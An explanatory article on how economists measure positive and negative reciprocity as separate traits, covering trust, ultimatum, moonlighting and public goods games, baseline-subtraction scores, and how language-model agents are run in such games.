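# Measuring positive and negative reciprocity as separate traits in people and artificial agents

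## What reciprocity is and which games show it

Reciprocity is the habit of answering good treatment with good and bad treatment with bad. A person shows positive reciprocity by giving up money or effort to benefit someone who was kind to them, and negative reciprocity by doing so to hurt someone who was unkind. The idea is old. *Fairness and Retaliation* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) quotes the Edda, a 13th-century collection of Norse verse, on the duty to "meet smiles with smiles and lies with treachery." Economists study both responses with small games played for real money, and researchers have begun to run some of the same games with artificial players.

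A single score of "cooperativeness" can hide differences in how people respond to favours and slights. Suppose Ana returns every favour but lets the matter drop when someone cheats her, while Ben never returns favours but will pay to punish anyone who cheats him. Each receives ten favours and suffers ten slights. If a tester counts costly responses in kind (favours returned plus slights avenged), Ana and Ben tie at ten points. If the tester instead counts gentle responses (favours returned plus slights forgiven), Ana scores twenty and Ben zero. But this second method gives ten points both to a person who returns every favour and avenges every slight and to a person who does neither. Telling all four people apart takes two scores, one for favours returned and one for slights avenged.

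A second score adds little information if the people who return favours are mostly the same people who retaliate, because people like Ana and Ben are then rare.

### What counts as reciprocity

Positive reciprocity is giving something up to benefit someone because they treated you kindly, beyond what you would have given anyway. Negative reciprocity is giving something up to harm someone because they treated you unkindly, beyond the harm you would have done anyway. These definitions exclude altruism, which Fehr and Gächter describe as unconditional kindness. Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, add that the other person's behaviour must have been intentional. To find out what a player would have done anyway, an experimenter needs a baseline condition with the same payoffs in which the partner made no choice.

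An act counts as reciprocity only if the person loses by it overall, and much everyday give and take doesn't qualify. Neighbours who lend each other tools, for example, expect to borrow again. When the same partners play repeatedly, even a purely selfish person has good reason to return favours and to retaliate, because both influence what the partner does next. Experimenters therefore rely heavily on one-shot games, which people play once, usually anonymously, with a partner they won't meet again, so future rewards can't explain their choices. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, consider this a sensible, conservative strategy, but warn that it may leave out important parts of real social relations.

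Strong reciprocity is the thesis that many people both reward kindness and punish unkindness, even when doing so leaves them worse off and they expect no future gain. Guala explains in *Reciprocity* that its supporters claim costly punishment can sustain cooperation even in one-shot games and in repeated games of finite length. Theorists of weak reciprocity emphasize the benefits of long-term cooperation and ways of deterring free riders that require little sacrifice. The strong thesis could mean either that a population contains many rewarders and many punishers, or that the same individuals do both. Reciprocity is a single trait only on the second reading.

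A trait is a tendency that differs between individuals, whether people or artificial agents, and persists across situations and over time. Fehr and Gächter come close to claiming that reciprocity is a trait when they call it "a rather stable behavioral response" of a non-negligible part of the population. In the one-shot experiments they survey, between 40 and 66 per cent of subjects make reciprocal choices and between 20 and 30 per cent behave completely selfishly. But these percentages describe single experiments, and they could stay the same from one experiment to the next even if different people reciprocated each time.

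Some formal models assume an answer from the start. In Matthew Rabin's model of 1993, as Fehr and Charness present it, a player tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

U = m + w × b × k

Here m is the player's own material payoff, b is how kind she believes her partner to be, k is how kind she is to the partner, and w, which is never negative, is the weight she gives to this sort of fairness. Unkindness counts as a negative number, so the product of b and k is positive, and she gains, when she is kind to a partner she believes is kind or unkind to one she believes is unkind. Because the same weight governs both responses, the equation can describe people who care a lot about reciprocity and people who care little, but not Ana or Ben. Describing them would require one weight for kind partners and another for unkind ones.

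### The games

The dictator game is the simplest and involves no reciprocity. One player, the dictator, divides $10 between herself and a recipient, who makes no decisions. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but people in this role give away about 20 per cent on average, according to Fehr and Charness. Since the recipient has done nothing, the gift cannot be a response to how the dictator was treated.

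In the trust game, the recipient gets a move. Players A and B start with $10 each. A may send B any part of her $10, the experimenter triples whatever she sends, and B may then return as much as he likes. If A sends it all, B holds $40; if he then returns $15, A finishes with $15 and B with $25, so both have gained. A purely selfish B returns nothing, and a selfish A who foresees this sends nothing. Only B's return can be positively reciprocal, because A moves first and her transfer is either a gift or a bet on what B will return. In the original experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, which Cox and Deck recount, 28 of 32 first movers sent more than the minimum of $1, and 11 of their 28 partners returned more than the first mover had sent. The game can't show negative reciprocity, because B has no way to punish A for sending nothing.

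In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A purely selfish responder takes any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest sum possible. Turning down $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so it may reflect negative reciprocity. Fehr and Gächter report that responders very often reject offers below 30 per cent, across hundreds of trials and even in a study where the sum at stake equalled three months' income. The one exception they knew of was the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who hardly ever rejected. The responder's choice cannot reveal positive reciprocity, because accepting a generous offer is also the most profitable thing to do. The proposer's motives are harder to identify, because an even split may come from generosity or, as Cox and Deck point out, from fear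 of a veto. Researchers who want one number per responder use the minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share that she will take. Ana's would be close to zero and Ben's would be high.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. With a common set of payoffs, both earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A purely selfish player in a one-shot game always defects, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. When the players choose simultaneously, neither has seen an action to reciprocate, so each can respond only to what she expects the other to do. When they move in turn, the second mover can show positive reciprocity by answering cooperation with cooperation. She gives up 2 points by doing so and raises her partner's payoff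 from 0 to 3. Fehr and Charness note that experimenters have widely observed this cooperation. Answering defection with defection does not meet the definition of negative reciprocity, because the retaliation is profitable: it earns the second mover 1 point where cooperating would earn 0.

A selfish player can do better by cooperating when the game is repeated. Suppose that after every round there is a 99 per cent chance of another, and that the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round over an expected 100 rounds, or 300 in all. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the expected 99 rounds that follow, or 104 in all. A selfish player would therefore cooperate, and her behaviour would look the same as Ana's.

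The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter describe, four people have 20 tokens each and simultaneously choose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every member. The group therefore gains 1.6 tokens, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a purely selfish member contributes nothing. If all four keep their tokens, they finish with 20 each; if all contribute everything, they finish with 32. A lone full contributor finishes with 8 and the others with 28. A contribution can be positively reciprocal when it responds to what the others gave in earlier rounds or to what the member expects them to give now. Contributing more when others contribute more, and less when they contribute less, is called conditional cooperation. Reduced contributions are ambiguous in the same way as retaliation in the prisoner's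 dilemma. A member may stop contributing out of resentment or out of greed, and Fehr and Gächter conclude that the two are indistinguishable.

A punishment stage separates them. After seeing what everyone contributed, each member may spend tokens to reduce another's income, and each token spent removes three. Purely selfish members never punish when they have nothing to gain from it later, though they may start contributing to avoid being punished. Any member who saw a free rider profit at her expense can now be negatively reciprocal. To test whether people punish for future gain, Fehr and Gächter ran the game in two ways. In one, they reshuffled 24 people into new groups for each of six rounds, so that no two met more than once. In the other, the same four people stayed together for ten rounds. Free riders lost almost the same share of their income either way, which is hard to explain if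 people punished only to get better behaviour from the same group later. Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003) reports that cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they could not.

Rejecting an offer and fining a free rider are both second-party punishment, in which the person who was wronged does the punishing. In the third-party punishment game, an outsider decides whether to punish. A plays the dictator game with B while C watches. C has her own money, say $5, and can spend it to reduce A's earnings, perhaps by $3 for each dollar spent. A purely selfish C keeps her $5. Fehr and Charness report that many observers do pay to punish unfair dictators. Under the strict definition this is not negative reciprocity, because A did nothing to C. It is a related willingness to punish on someone else's behalf, and a person might well have only one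 of these two traits.

### From single moves to a score for each person

A responder in a one-shot ultimatum game sees a single offer. If that offer is generous, the experimenter learns nothing about her readiness to punish. The strategy method avoids this problem by asking a player how she would respond to every possible move by her partner before she knows the actual move. Only her answer to the actual move counts for payment. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give the example of a game in which the first mover could either end play at once or pass the decision to a responder. Only 5 of 66 first movers passed, so direct play would have produced five responses instead of the 66 collected with the strategy method.

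People who fill in a list of responses in advance, as the strategy method requires, may not behave as they would in the heat of the moment. Of the 29 comparisons between the strategy method and direct response that Brandts and Charness collected, 16 found no difference, 4 found one and 9 gave mixed results. The methods differed most clearly on punishment. In an earlier experiment by Brandts and Charness, 56 per cent of players who responded directly punished a partner who had deceived them and then chosen an unfavourable action, against 28 per cent under the strategy method. Rewarding was also less common under the strategy method, at 17.1 against 23.1 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant. Cox and Deck, however, found no difference in a small ultimatum game, where 79 per cent of second movers accepted an $8/$2 split in direct play and 25 out of 30 did so under the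 strategy method. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* (Chen and Schonger, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. The two methods are equivalent if players care only about money, but players may care about other things too. If a study using the strategy method finds less punishing than rewarding, the method may therefore be part of the reason.

With two scores for each person, researchers can calculate a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how far people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 return money in the trust game and 50 reject a $2 offer in the ultimatum game. If the same 50 people do both, the correlation is +1. If the rejecters are exactly those who returned nothing, it is −1. If 25 of the returners reject and 25 accept, it is 0, and knowing that somebody returns favours doesn't help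 predict whether she retaliates. The group averages are the same in all three cases. Fehr and Gächter reported in 2000 an emerging consensus that people are more inclined to punish harm than to reward kindness, but this is a difference in averages and doesn't show whether reciprocity is one trait or two.

### How a language model plays

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and a language-model agent combines such a model with an outer program that describes a situation to it and acts on its replies. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the outer program writes a prompt (the text the model is to answer) each round, sends it to the model, extracts the move from the reply and updates the payoffs. The prompt must supply whatever the model is to know about the game so far; in *Tracking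 Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), it lists the payoffs, the chance of another round and up to ten recent rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) limits the reply to a single letter, B for blue or Y for yellow. The colours stand in for "cooperate" and "defect" to make it less likely that the model recognises a famous game and answers from what it has read about it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) instead has the model reason in up to 500 words before it commits to a move. The partner may be another model or a scripted opponent, which follows a rule the experimenter fixes in advance; *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses four such rules, including one that opens with cooperation and then copies the model's previous move. The wording of the prompt matters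 a good deal, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested several prompts in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent play. Both *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* and *The Memory Curse* instruct the model to maximise its own total payoff, so a model that declines to give up payoff for revenge in these studies may only be following that instruction.

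## Separating reciprocity from altruism, dislike of inequality, spite and self-interest

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game may be angry, and a second mover who sends back $15 in the trust game may be grateful. Either may instead care only about who ends up with how much money. In that case, they would have made the same choice if nobody had treated them well or badly, so the choice is not reciprocity.

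### What a rejection or a repayment can hide

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model in 1999 in which people value their own money but dislike unequal payoffs. For a player who has less than the other, it amounts to

U = own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff)

where α is the strength of her dislike of being behind. If she accepts $2 and the proposer keeps $8, the gap is $6 and the outcome is worth 2 − 6α to her. If she rejects, both get nothing and the outcome is worth 0. Anyone with α above 1/3 therefore rejects. Nothing in the calculation depends on who made the offer, so she would reject the same split from a computer. She does no more harm than she would have done anyway, which means that her negative reciprocity is zero.

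The same formula gives her minimum acceptable offer. She accepts m dollars out of 10 if m − α(10 − 2m) is at least zero, so the lowest offer she will take is 10α / (1 + 2α) dollars. This is $2 when α is 1/3 and $3.33 when α is 1, and it approaches $5 as α grows. An experimenter who ranks responders by their minimum acceptable offers may therefore be ranking them by how much they dislike being behind.

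Spite can lead to the same rejection. Suppose that each dollar the proposer has lowers the responder's utility by s, however he got it. Accepting is then worth 2 − 8s, and she rejects if s is above 1/4. To tell spite from inequality aversion, an experimenter can make her richer than the other player and let her destroy some of his money. Inequality aversion gives her no reason to do this, but spite does. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) reports that players in "joy of destruction" experiments reduced other people's payoffs in almost 40 per cent of concealed decisions, although they gained nothing directly by it.

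Repayments in the trust game are just as ambiguous. Suppose A has sent all her money, so that B holds $40 and A has nothing. B is an unconditional altruist who returns whatever amount r makes this sum largest:

ln(40 − r) + ⅓ × ln(r)

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as the amount of money grows, so an extra dollar counts for more when the person receiving it has less. B's own money counts three times as heavily as A's. The sum is largest at r = 10, so B returns $10, and he would give A the same $10 if a lottery had left him with $40 and her with nothing. Inequality aversion can produce a larger repayment. Each dollar B gives A closes the gap between them by $2, so if he dislikes each dollar of his advantage more than losing 50 cents, he keeps giving until both have $20.

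Researchers could easily mistake general kindness for positive reciprocity. For example, people who score high on honesty-humility, a personality trait that combines sincerity, modesty and fairness, return more money in trust games. Zhao and colleagues point to earlier research in which this link did not depend on how much the first mover had trusted them, so such people seem to be kind to everyone.

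Having people play the game only once removes most selfish reasons for a costly reply, but they can still make mistakes. In Cox and Deck's experiments, when players could choose between $5 for each player and nothing for either, up to 8 per cent chose nothing. Only extreme spite or carelessness would explain that choice, and an experimenter who counts every rejection as punishment would include it.

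### Scoring each trait as a difference

The remedy is to observe the same choice twice, once after the partner has acted and once in the baseline condition. Each trait then gets its own score:

Positive reciprocity = amount given after a kind act − amount given at the same payoffs in the baseline condition

Negative reciprocity = harm done after an unkind act − harm done at the same payoffs in the baseline condition

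In both conditions, giving or harming must cost the player the same nonzero amount. Altruism, inequality aversion and spite depend only on the payoffs, so they affect behavior equally in both conditions and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose Carla returns $15 out of $40 in the trust game and also gives $15 in the baseline, where she receives the $40 by chance. Her score for positive reciprocity is 0. Dev returns only $10 but gives $2 in the baseline, so he scores 8 and is the more reciprocal of the two, even though he repays less.

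The subtraction works less well when there are only two possible answers. A responder with α of 1/2 rejects $2 even from a computer, so her score is 0 no matter how angry she would be at a person who made the same offer. Experimenters can reduce this problem by letting players choose how much to give or destroy, or by varying the price of doing so.

Researchers also have to decide what should replace the partner's choice. Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj, in *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, draw on a distinction that Sally Blount made in 1995. A player may believe that the other person chose the payoffs for his own benefit, that a third party with nothing to gain chose them, or that nobody did. A player can't attribute a third party's choice to greed, but may still resent the intention behind it. Even a lottery isn't always neutral. Cox and Deck cite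 an experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels in which people rejected an unfavourable, lopsided offer more often if the lottery that produced it was biased towards the other player.

### Cox's three games

The economist James Cox addressed this problem with what he calls a triadic design, which combines the game of interest with two dictator games that have the same payoffs. In the first dictator game, the second mover has no choice to make, so it shows what first movers do when they have no response to hope for or fear. The second removes the first mover's choice instead, and what second movers do when they have nothing to reciprocate is the baseline for measuring both positive and negative reciprocity.

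Cox and colleagues applied the design to the moonlighting game, which Klaus Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner introduced in 2000. It extends the trust game so that the first mover can be unkind as well as kind. Each player starts with 10 euro. The first mover may give the second mover up to 10 euro, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 5 euro, which is not multiplied. The second mover can then give money back, which is not multiplied either, or pay 1 euro to remove 3 euro from the first mover.

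Motives other than reciprocity can explain both kinds of reply here. If the first mover gives 7 euro, she has 3 and the second mover has 31, so an altruist might well send some back. If she takes 5, she has 15 and he has 5. Spending 1 euro to punish her changes the payoffs to 12 and 4, which narrows the gap from 10 to 8. Under the inequality-aversion formula, anyone with α above 1/2 would prefer to do this, even if the unequal split had not come from her taking money.

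In the baseline, Cox and colleagues gave 30 new pairs the account balances that first movers had created in the real game. The new players didn't know where the balances came from. If they had known, they might have rewarded or punished their partner for what someone else had done. The table compares the two conditions.

| Second movers | After a first mover's choice | Same balances, no choice |
|---|---|---|
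| Who had received money: number who gave some back | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Average given back | 8.71 euro | 0.93 euro |
| Who had lost money: number who paid to punish | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Average net loss to the first mover | 4.54 euro | 1.46 euro |

Positive reciprocity is therefore 8.71 − 0.93, or 7.78 euro, far more than chance would produce. The contrast was clearest among second movers who had received the maximum of 30 euro. All five who received it as a real gift gave back between 10 and 20 euro, while all five of their counterparts in the baseline kept everything.

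Negative reciprocity comes to 3.08 euro of extra harm. Because each euro spent on punishment removes three, this cost the second movers only about 1 euro each. The difference was not statistically significant, and Cox and colleagues concluded that second movers did not show significant negative reciprocity. Their data don't rule it out, though, because the averages and spreads they report imply a margin of error of a little over 4 euro either way, so the true figure could be zero or about 7 euro. The three people who paid to punish a partner who had done nothing are more informative. Without the baseline, an experimenter would have attributed their counterparts' punishments to revenge too.

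First movers seem to have anticipated how second movers would reply. Fourteen of the 30 gave money when the second mover could reply, but only two first movers did so when he couldn't, so most of the giving was done in the hope of being repaid. Those who gave made an average profit of 1.93 euro, while those who took money roughly broke even once second movers had replied.

Different people took part in each condition, so the experiment measures reciprocity in the group, not in each person. Cox and colleagues would have preferred to test the same people throughout, but they thought it unworkable because one decision affects the next. For example, people give more in a dictator game when they know that another task will follow. Researchers who want to know whether the same people both reward and punish have to accept this risk and try to limit it.

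### The same offer with different alternatives

Another way to isolate reciprocity is to keep the offer fixed and vary who or what makes it. In Blount's study of ultimatum-style bargaining, a random device made some of the offers. If responders cared only about payoffs, they would treat these offers the same as identical offers from a proposer. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, te Velde and Weber, 2014) cites her study among the evidence that the intention behind an offer is a critical part of what drives the response.

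Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher left the proposer in charge but changed what else he could have offered. In each of their four small ultimatum games, which Cox and Deck describe, the proposer could offer a split of $8 for himself and $2 for the responder. The games differ only in the other split available to him:

| Alternative (proposer/responder) | What choosing $8/$2 reveals |
|---|---|
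| $5/$5 | He passed up an even split to get more for himself |
| $2/$8 | He declined to make a sacrifice |
| $8/$2 | Nothing, because he had no real choice |
| $10/$0 | He gave up $2 for the responder |

An $8/$2 offer gives the responder the same payoffs to accept or reject in all four games, so inequality aversion and spite predict the same rejection rate in each. Negative reciprocity predicts the most rejections when the proposer could have split the money evenly. The game in which both options are $8/$2 serves as a baseline because the proposer has no real choice. A responder who rejects the offer there objects to the payoffs themselves, while one who rejects it only when the alternative was $5/$5 objects to what the proposer did. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders rejected $8/$2 more often when an even split had been possible than when the proposer had no alternative.

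Cox and Deck reached a different result with the $5/$5 game on its own. When a proposer chose $8/$2, 21 per cent of responders rejected it. When a coin flip chose it, 3 out of 13 (23 per cent) rejected it. The difference score for negative reciprocity was therefore slightly below zero. However, 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the true rejection rate after a coin flip were only 10 per cent, a sample of 13 would still contain three or more rejections about 13 per cent of the time.

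Cox and Deck's responders also rejected less often than those of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher. Cox and Deck ruled out the strategy method as the reason, since using it made no difference. They suspect that playing all four games together makes rejection more common. A responder who has just seen a proposer with no choice may find it more blatant when another proposer passes up an even split. The two experiments also differed in currency, culture and privacy, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, measured negative reciprocity depends partly on which other games a test includes.

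### Estimating both traits in the same people

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) had students in Zurich each make 117 choices in February 2010 and the same 117 in May. Of the 174 students who came both times, the researchers excluded 14 for very inconsistent choices and analysed the remaining 160.

Their model describes a player by the weight W that she puts on her partner's payoff:

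U = (1 − W) × own payoff + W × partner's payoff

W = a if she is behind, or b if she is ahead, plus p if the partner was kind, plus n if the partner was unkind

(The original uses α, β, γ and δ for a, b, p and n.) An altruist has positive a and b, while a spiteful person has negative values for both. Someone who dislikes being behind has a negative a, equal in size to the α of the inequality-aversion formula. A positive p represents positive reciprocity, and a negative n represents negative reciprocity. Unlike Rabin's model, this one can describe both Ana, who has a high p and an n of zero, and Ben, who has a p of zero and a strongly negative n.

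To estimate a and b, Bruhin and colleagues used 39 dictator games in which the player chose between two ways of dividing points. The games varied how many points the player had to give up to help or hurt her partner. A player will give up c points so that her partner gains one if W / (1 − W) is greater than c. When c is 1, for example, she gives only if W is above 0.5. The value of c at which she stops giving therefore reveals her W.

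The players then faced the same 39 choices twice more, once after a kind move by their partner and once after an unkind one. In one kind case, the partner could have imposed 550 points for the player and 530 for himself. He instead let her choose between 1,050 for her with 270 for him and 690 for her with 390 for him. Either way, she gains at least 140 points and he loses at least 140. In one unkind case, he gave up an allocation of 590 for her and 880 for himself, and let her choose between 450 for her with 1,020 for him and 210 for her with 720 for him. She can punish him by taking the second option, which lowers her payoff by 240 points and his by 300. Any difference between her choices here and in the matching dictator game, where the partner made no move, is attributed to p or n. This works like the difference score but also accounts for the cost of each choice.

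For the average player in February, a was 0.083, b was 0.261, p was 0.072 and n was −0.042. This player would give up about 33 cents to give a poorer partner $1, and at most 50 cents if the partner had been kind. People's concern for payoffs affected their choices considerably more than how the partner had treated them. Negative reciprocity was not stronger than positive reciprocity, although several earlier studies had reported that it was.

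Averages can hide large differences between people, so Bruhin and colleagues also sorted the players into types. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes a small number of types and uses the players' choices to estimate each type's preferences, how common it is and which type each person most probably belongs to. The sorting was clearest with three types. Each table cell shows the estimate for February and then for May, and an asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

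| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Averse to being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 41% / 36% | 47% / 54% | 12% / 10% |
| a (when behind) | 0.159 / 0.193 | 0.065 / 0.061 | −0.437 / −0.328 |
| b (when ahead) | 0.463 / 0.494 | 0.130 / 0.095 | −0.147* / −0.048* |
| p (after kindness) | 0.151 / 0.099 | −0.001* / −0.005* | 0.170* / −0.028* |
| n (after unkindness) | −0.053 / −0.082 | −0.027 / −0.019 | −0.077* / −0.015* |

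None of the three groups was purely selfish. The strong altruists reciprocate both kindness and unkindness, and kindness affects them strongly. When ahead, they would pay 86 cents to give an ordinary partner $1, and $1.59 if the partner had been kind. The moderate altruists show no positive reciprocity and a small amount of negative reciprocity. Members of the third group mainly dislike being behind, and their partner's behavior has no reliable effect on them. Bruhin and colleagues write that this group would pay 78 cents to take $1 from a richer partner, but their formula gives about 30 cents (0.437 / 1.437 = 0.30).

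A responder rejects $2 out of $10 if W is below −1/3. On the February estimates in the table, someone from the third group would reject the offer whoever made it, because −0.437 is already below that threshold. The other two groups would accept it even from an unkind proposer, because their W stays above zero after n is added. If these numbers held in every game, ultimatum rejections would come almost entirely from dislike of being behind rather than from negative reciprocity.

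The model's predictions don't hold in every game. In May the same people played two games in which they could pay 10, 20 or 30 points to raise or lower their partner's payoff by ten times as much. In one, the partner could choose 600 points each or take 900 and leave the player 300. The model predicted that neither kind of altruist would ever punish, yet both did when the partner took the 900. It also predicted that people averse to being behind would never repay trust, but in a series of trust games they often did when the cost was low or moderate. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games.

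The players' ratings of the original moves fit this explanation. After the February session, they rated a sample of the partner's moves from 1 (very unkind) to 5 (very kind). The nine kind moves averaged about 4.5, well above the midpoint of 3, while the nine unkind ones averaged 2.5, only slightly below it. Since the players had experienced real kindness but only mild unkindness, one would expect a small n. They also answered by the strategy method, which may reduce punishment further. A fair comparison of the two traits would need kind and unkind acts of similar strength.

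The estimates also help show whether these responses persist over time, as a trait must. Three months later, 121 of the 160 players were still in the same type, but the types differ mainly in a and b, so this is stronger evidence of stable attitudes to payoffs than of stable reciprocity. The average p fell from 0.072 to 0.029, which was statistically significant, while the average n hardly changed. Separate estimates for each person varied widely and showed no clusters in p and n, and Bruhin and colleagues warn that much of that variation may be noise.

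Students may also be unusual. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which about two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. No such type appeared in the Zurich student sample. A raw count of rejections or repayments may therefore be an even less reliable measure of reciprocity in the wider population.

### A baseline for each person in six short games

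Bruhin and colleagues needed a statistical model and 117 decisions per person. Zhao and colleagues gave two groups of 304 and 256 people a much shorter test, with six variations on the dictator game. In three of the games, players divided a fixed sum, so giving the partner more meant keeping less. In the other three, which Zhao and colleagues call the generosity game, the player's own payoff was fixed and the player decided only how much the partner would get. Players met each version with a partner who had helped them, one who had hurt them and one with whom they had no history.

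Everyone played all six games, so each person serves as their own baseline. As expected, players gave more in the generosity game, where giving is free, than in the dictator game. They gave still more to a partner who had helped them. In the dictator version, the extra amount given to a helpful partner directly measures positive reciprocity.

The games can't measure negative reciprocity in the same way. A player who gives less to a partner who hurt her saves money in the dictator game and loses nothing in the generosity game. She doesn't pay to do harm in either game, so giving less doesn't count as negative reciprocity. To cover both traits, the test would need another game in which reducing the partner's payoff costs the player something, again with and without a prior unkind act.

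In the generosity game, a player chooses her partner's payoff while her own is fixed. If she cuts the payoff of a partner with no history, she can't be acting from self-interest or revenge, but she may dislike being behind or be spiteful. Zhao and colleagues report from earlier research that most people in this game choose the maximum for the partner, a substantial share prefer equal payoffs and a minority choose the minimum.

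### When social pressure passes for reciprocity

Subtracting a baseline removes motives that are the same in both conditions. Malmendier and colleagues argue that researchers have overlooked a motive that differs between them. People may return a favour because refusing would make them feel uncomfortable or look greedy, even if they don't want to benefit the other person.

They illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that 65 per cent of dictators share their money, and that the figure rises to 80 per cent when recipients can first send them a small gift. It would be wrong to conclude that 80 per cent wanted to be kind, since some of the original 65 per cent may have shared under pressure. Subtracting the baseline avoids that error, because only the additional 15 percentage points count as positive reciprocity. But it doesn't correct for any pressure the gift itself adds, so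 some of the 15 points may not be goodwill either.

Malmendier and colleagues gave some dictators a way to avoid the decision. People who share only because refusing is awkward have a reason to take it, while people who want to share do not. Earlier studies had shown that this awkwardness matters for ordinary giving. Many people avoided being asked when Edward Lazear and colleagues let them opt out of a dictator game, and when Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues told them in advance when a charity collector would call at the door.

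The same thing happened after a gift. Dictators who had received one gave more than in the neutral game, but the increase did not persist when they could opt out. They opted out about as often as in the neutral game. Malmendier and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that separates wanting to give from feeling obliged to, and estimated that the pressure to give was about equally strong with and without the gift. If that is right, subtracting giving in the neutral game from giving after a gift removes the effect of pressure, and the extra giving comes from a change in how dictators feel about their partner. This conclusion depends on the model, though, and the raw opt-out result supports it less well.

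Cox and Deck's trust experiments give more reason for concern, because the difference score depended on whether the experimenters could see people's choices. In their game, the second mover could keep $20 and leave the first mover nothing, or keep $12.50 and give her $7.50. When neither the other players nor the experimenters could know who had chosen what, 24 per cent shared, against 33 per cent in the baseline, so there was no positive reciprocity. In an earlier experiment by Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith, with smaller groups and choices visible to the experimenters, 75 per cent shared. Cox and Deck replicated that result and ran a baseline with the same lack of privacy, in which 33 per cent shared. The difference score was therefore about 42 percentage points when the experimenters could see the choices, and slightly negative when they couldn't. Doubling the payoffs made no difference.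 Being observed changed how people responded to trust but not how much they shared in the baseline, so subtracting the baseline didn't remove its effect.

However, observation by the experimenter can't be the whole explanation. The moonlighting experiment was equally private, with players collecting payments from coded mailboxes, and second movers still returned far more after a gift than in the baseline. Their partners could see the amount returned, so second movers may have been concerned about their partners' opinion of them.

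Negative reciprocity is more vulnerable to the objection. Malmendier and colleagues estimate that people feel less pressure to share with someone who has treated them unkindly. A dictator who gives less to such a person may therefore just feel free to keep the money, without wishing to hurt him. This doesn't explain every dictator's behavior in the experiment, because some who could have avoided an unkind recipient chose to face the decision and then gave him nothing.

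## How conditional cooperation is measured

Most studies of the public goods game measure conditional cooperation rather than a difference from a baseline. They use the strategy method, in which each person states how much she would contribute for every possible amount the others might contribute. Her answers may reflect positive reciprocity, but they can't show whether she would pay to punish anyone.

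### Filling in a contribution schedule

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) introduced the method in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, with 44 students in Zurich. The students played the four-person public goods game once, again with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Before starting, they all correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs. Each student then made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had done.

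The student first chose an unconditional contribution, a single number of tokens between 0 and 20. She then filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each whole-number average that the other three members might contribute. In each row, she wrote how many tokens she would give in that case. The completed table is her contribution schedule.

Both decisions had to affect earnings, or the students might have answered carelessly. When everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to pick a member of each group. That member's contribution came from her table, while the other three gave their unconditional amounts. In an example from Fischbacher and colleagues, the four unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die picks the fourth member. The others gave 6 on average, and her table entry for that average is 5, which replaces her 10. The project therefore receives 4 +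 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens, and she finishes with 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2 tokens. If her entry had been 0, she would have finished with 27.2.

A purely selfish student who understands the game therefore writes 0 in all 21 rows. She can't influence the others, because their contributions are already fixed when her table is applied and there are no later rounds.

### From a schedule to a slope and a type

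Suppose Elena fills in her table as follows, showing only every fifth row:

| Others' average contribution | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena's contribution | 0 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Her slope is the number of extra tokens she gives for each extra token the others give on average. The usual way to find it is to fit a straight line to the table. The top row averages 10 and the bottom row averages 6. For each column, multiply the distance of the top number from 10 by the distance of the bottom number from 6, then add up the results:

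(−10)(−6) + (−5)(−2) + (0)(−1) + (5)(2) + (10)(7) = 150

Dividing by 250, the sum of the squared distances in the top row, gives a slope of 0.6. A slope of 1 with no tokens given in the first column would mean she always matched the others exactly.

Elena's type depends on whether her schedule rises, and hardly at all on how steeply. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) classifies a person as a conditional cooperator if her contributions never fall and rise at least once, or if they have a statistically significant positive rank correlation (one based only on the order of the numbers) with the others' contributions. Elena qualifies easily, but so would someone who wrote 0 in the first 20 rows and 1 in the last, whose slope is about 0.01. A free rider writes 0 in every row.

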